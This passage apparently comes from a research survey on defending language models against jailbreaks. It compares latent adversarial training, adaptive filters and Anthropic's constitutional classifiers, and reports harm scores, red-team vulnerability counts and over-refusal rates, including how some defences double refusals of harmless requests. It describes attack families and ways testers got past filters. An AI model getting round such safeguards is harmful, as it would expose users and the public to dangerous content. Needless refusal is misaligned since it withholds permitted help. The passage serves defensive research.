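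*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier latent methods cover too few kinds of harmful behaviour because each step finds only one change to the model's activations. Its attack learns many changes at an early layer and records the average shift that each produces at a deeper layer. It then maximizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix whose columns are these shifts. For two shifts of length 1, the norm is about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular, so the attack scores higher when it finds different ways to make the model misbehave.

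The next table covers two families that differ greatly from plain harmful requests. The first two result columns show average harm scores out of 100. The last shows the percentage of requests refused on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The ranges cover four earlier latent methods, including DAT.

| Model and training | Other languages | Code-based | Harmless requests refused |
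|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no defence | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, earlier methods | 5.6–6.4 | 18.9–20.2 | 15.4–21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, target-free | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 10.0 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, earlier methods | 4.1–4.6 | 18.7–19.2 | 27.4–38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, target-free | 3.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |

The earlier methods more than halve the harm from prompts in other languages but reduce the harm from code-based prompts by less than a fifth. The target-free method, which trains without jailbreak examples, protects much better against code-based prompts. This seems to be because the learned changes it trains on are varied. Training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 changes worked as well as training on all of them, and training on a single change worked much worse.

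Even so, needless refusals about double on both models. The increase might be larger on another test, because the training data included 1,000 borderline requests from OR-Bench, though none from the test set. Chen and colleagues report results for each attack family separately, so the share of requests on which a model resists all seven attacks is unknown.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) also simulates jailbroken activations instead of training on jailbreak prompts and reports consistent gains across six families. Attacks optimised against the defended model succeeded more often than standard ones, but much less often than attacks on the undefended model.

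### Learning a new family from a few examples

Drawing lessons from computer vision, Peng and colleagues propose watching for new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly, instead of trying to build a model that resists them all. Continual robust training similarly updates an image classifier after each new attack. Peng and colleagues tested their proposal with six jailbreak strategies and three language models. For each strategy, another language model wrote 1,000 prompts similar to the successful examples. The researchers used these prompts to train a filter that screens prompts.

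With one example per strategy, the best method reduced the success of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of altered versions of the same strategies by 93.6%. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Automatically written text-matching rules also worked well against the original strategies but were much weaker against the altered ones.

The altered versions are new members of known families, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against a new family. It also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak, but by then the attacker already has the answer.

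Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the security company Sangfor updates a filter to handle new jailbreak techniques. The system derives rewriting rules from at least 30 examples of a new technique, then applies combinations of these rules to ordinary requests already labelled harmful or harmless. Each rewritten request keeps its label, and about half of the roughly 4,000 training examples are harmless, so the filter learns not to block a request just because its form is unusual.

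An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without anyone taking over. These figures are for the whole process, so they don't show how much the recombined rules contribute. Some of the threats involved new subjects, such as requests for help with gambling, rather than new forms of attack. The image experiments have no equivalent to new subjects because their classes never change.

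Other adaptive filters report similar progress:

- *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed a median of two update steps to reach its best defence rate against a new attack, compared with four for another filter, LlamaGuard. It also retained more of what it had learned earlier.
- *DARWIN* (2026) trains a filter against an attacker that keeps developing new strategies. The filter caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average over nine benchmarks.
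- *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak data and research at intervals that the user chooses, such as weekly or monthly, and adds what it finds to its knowledge bases.

A defence with high average robustness can still be weak against one family of attacks, just as it can be weak against one norm. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) reports results by attack, and its defence lowered the median harm score in 21 of 23 conditions. But one attack that searches automatically for effective strings still had a median harm score of 8, close to the top of the scale, because it can repeat its search after small changes to the input.

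### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic designs its filters around harmful content rather than a list of jailbreak families. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses a constitution, a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content, to generate training data for two classifiers. One checks the prompt and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data.

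In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be recognisably harmful when read with the request that produced it. To save computation, they then put a small classifier first and passed only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's activations, which takes almost no computation to run. The final score combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

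The classifiers in these tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Human testers looked for a single jailbreak that would work on eight forbidden questions. A vulnerability counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
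|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In this test, the testers had to find one attack that succeeds on many requests, whereas union accuracy counts a failure if any attack succeeds on a single request. A system could therefore do well here and still answer individual questions under different jailbreaks. In another way, the test is harder to pass than a fixed list of attacks, because the testers could use any family of attacks or invent a new one.

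The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if vulnerabilities occurred independently. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards for testers changed. The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence that the final system is the most robust.

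No tester found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Nobody in the main test found one for the two-classifier cascade either, but experts outside that programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find ways around defences that once worked.

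The refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the rates for adversarially trained models, but they aren't directly comparable. The 0.05% covers all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month, most of which presumably had nothing to do with weapons, whereas XSTest and OR-Bench consist of requests chosen to provoke needless refusals. Scientists may notice the filter more than other users do, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.
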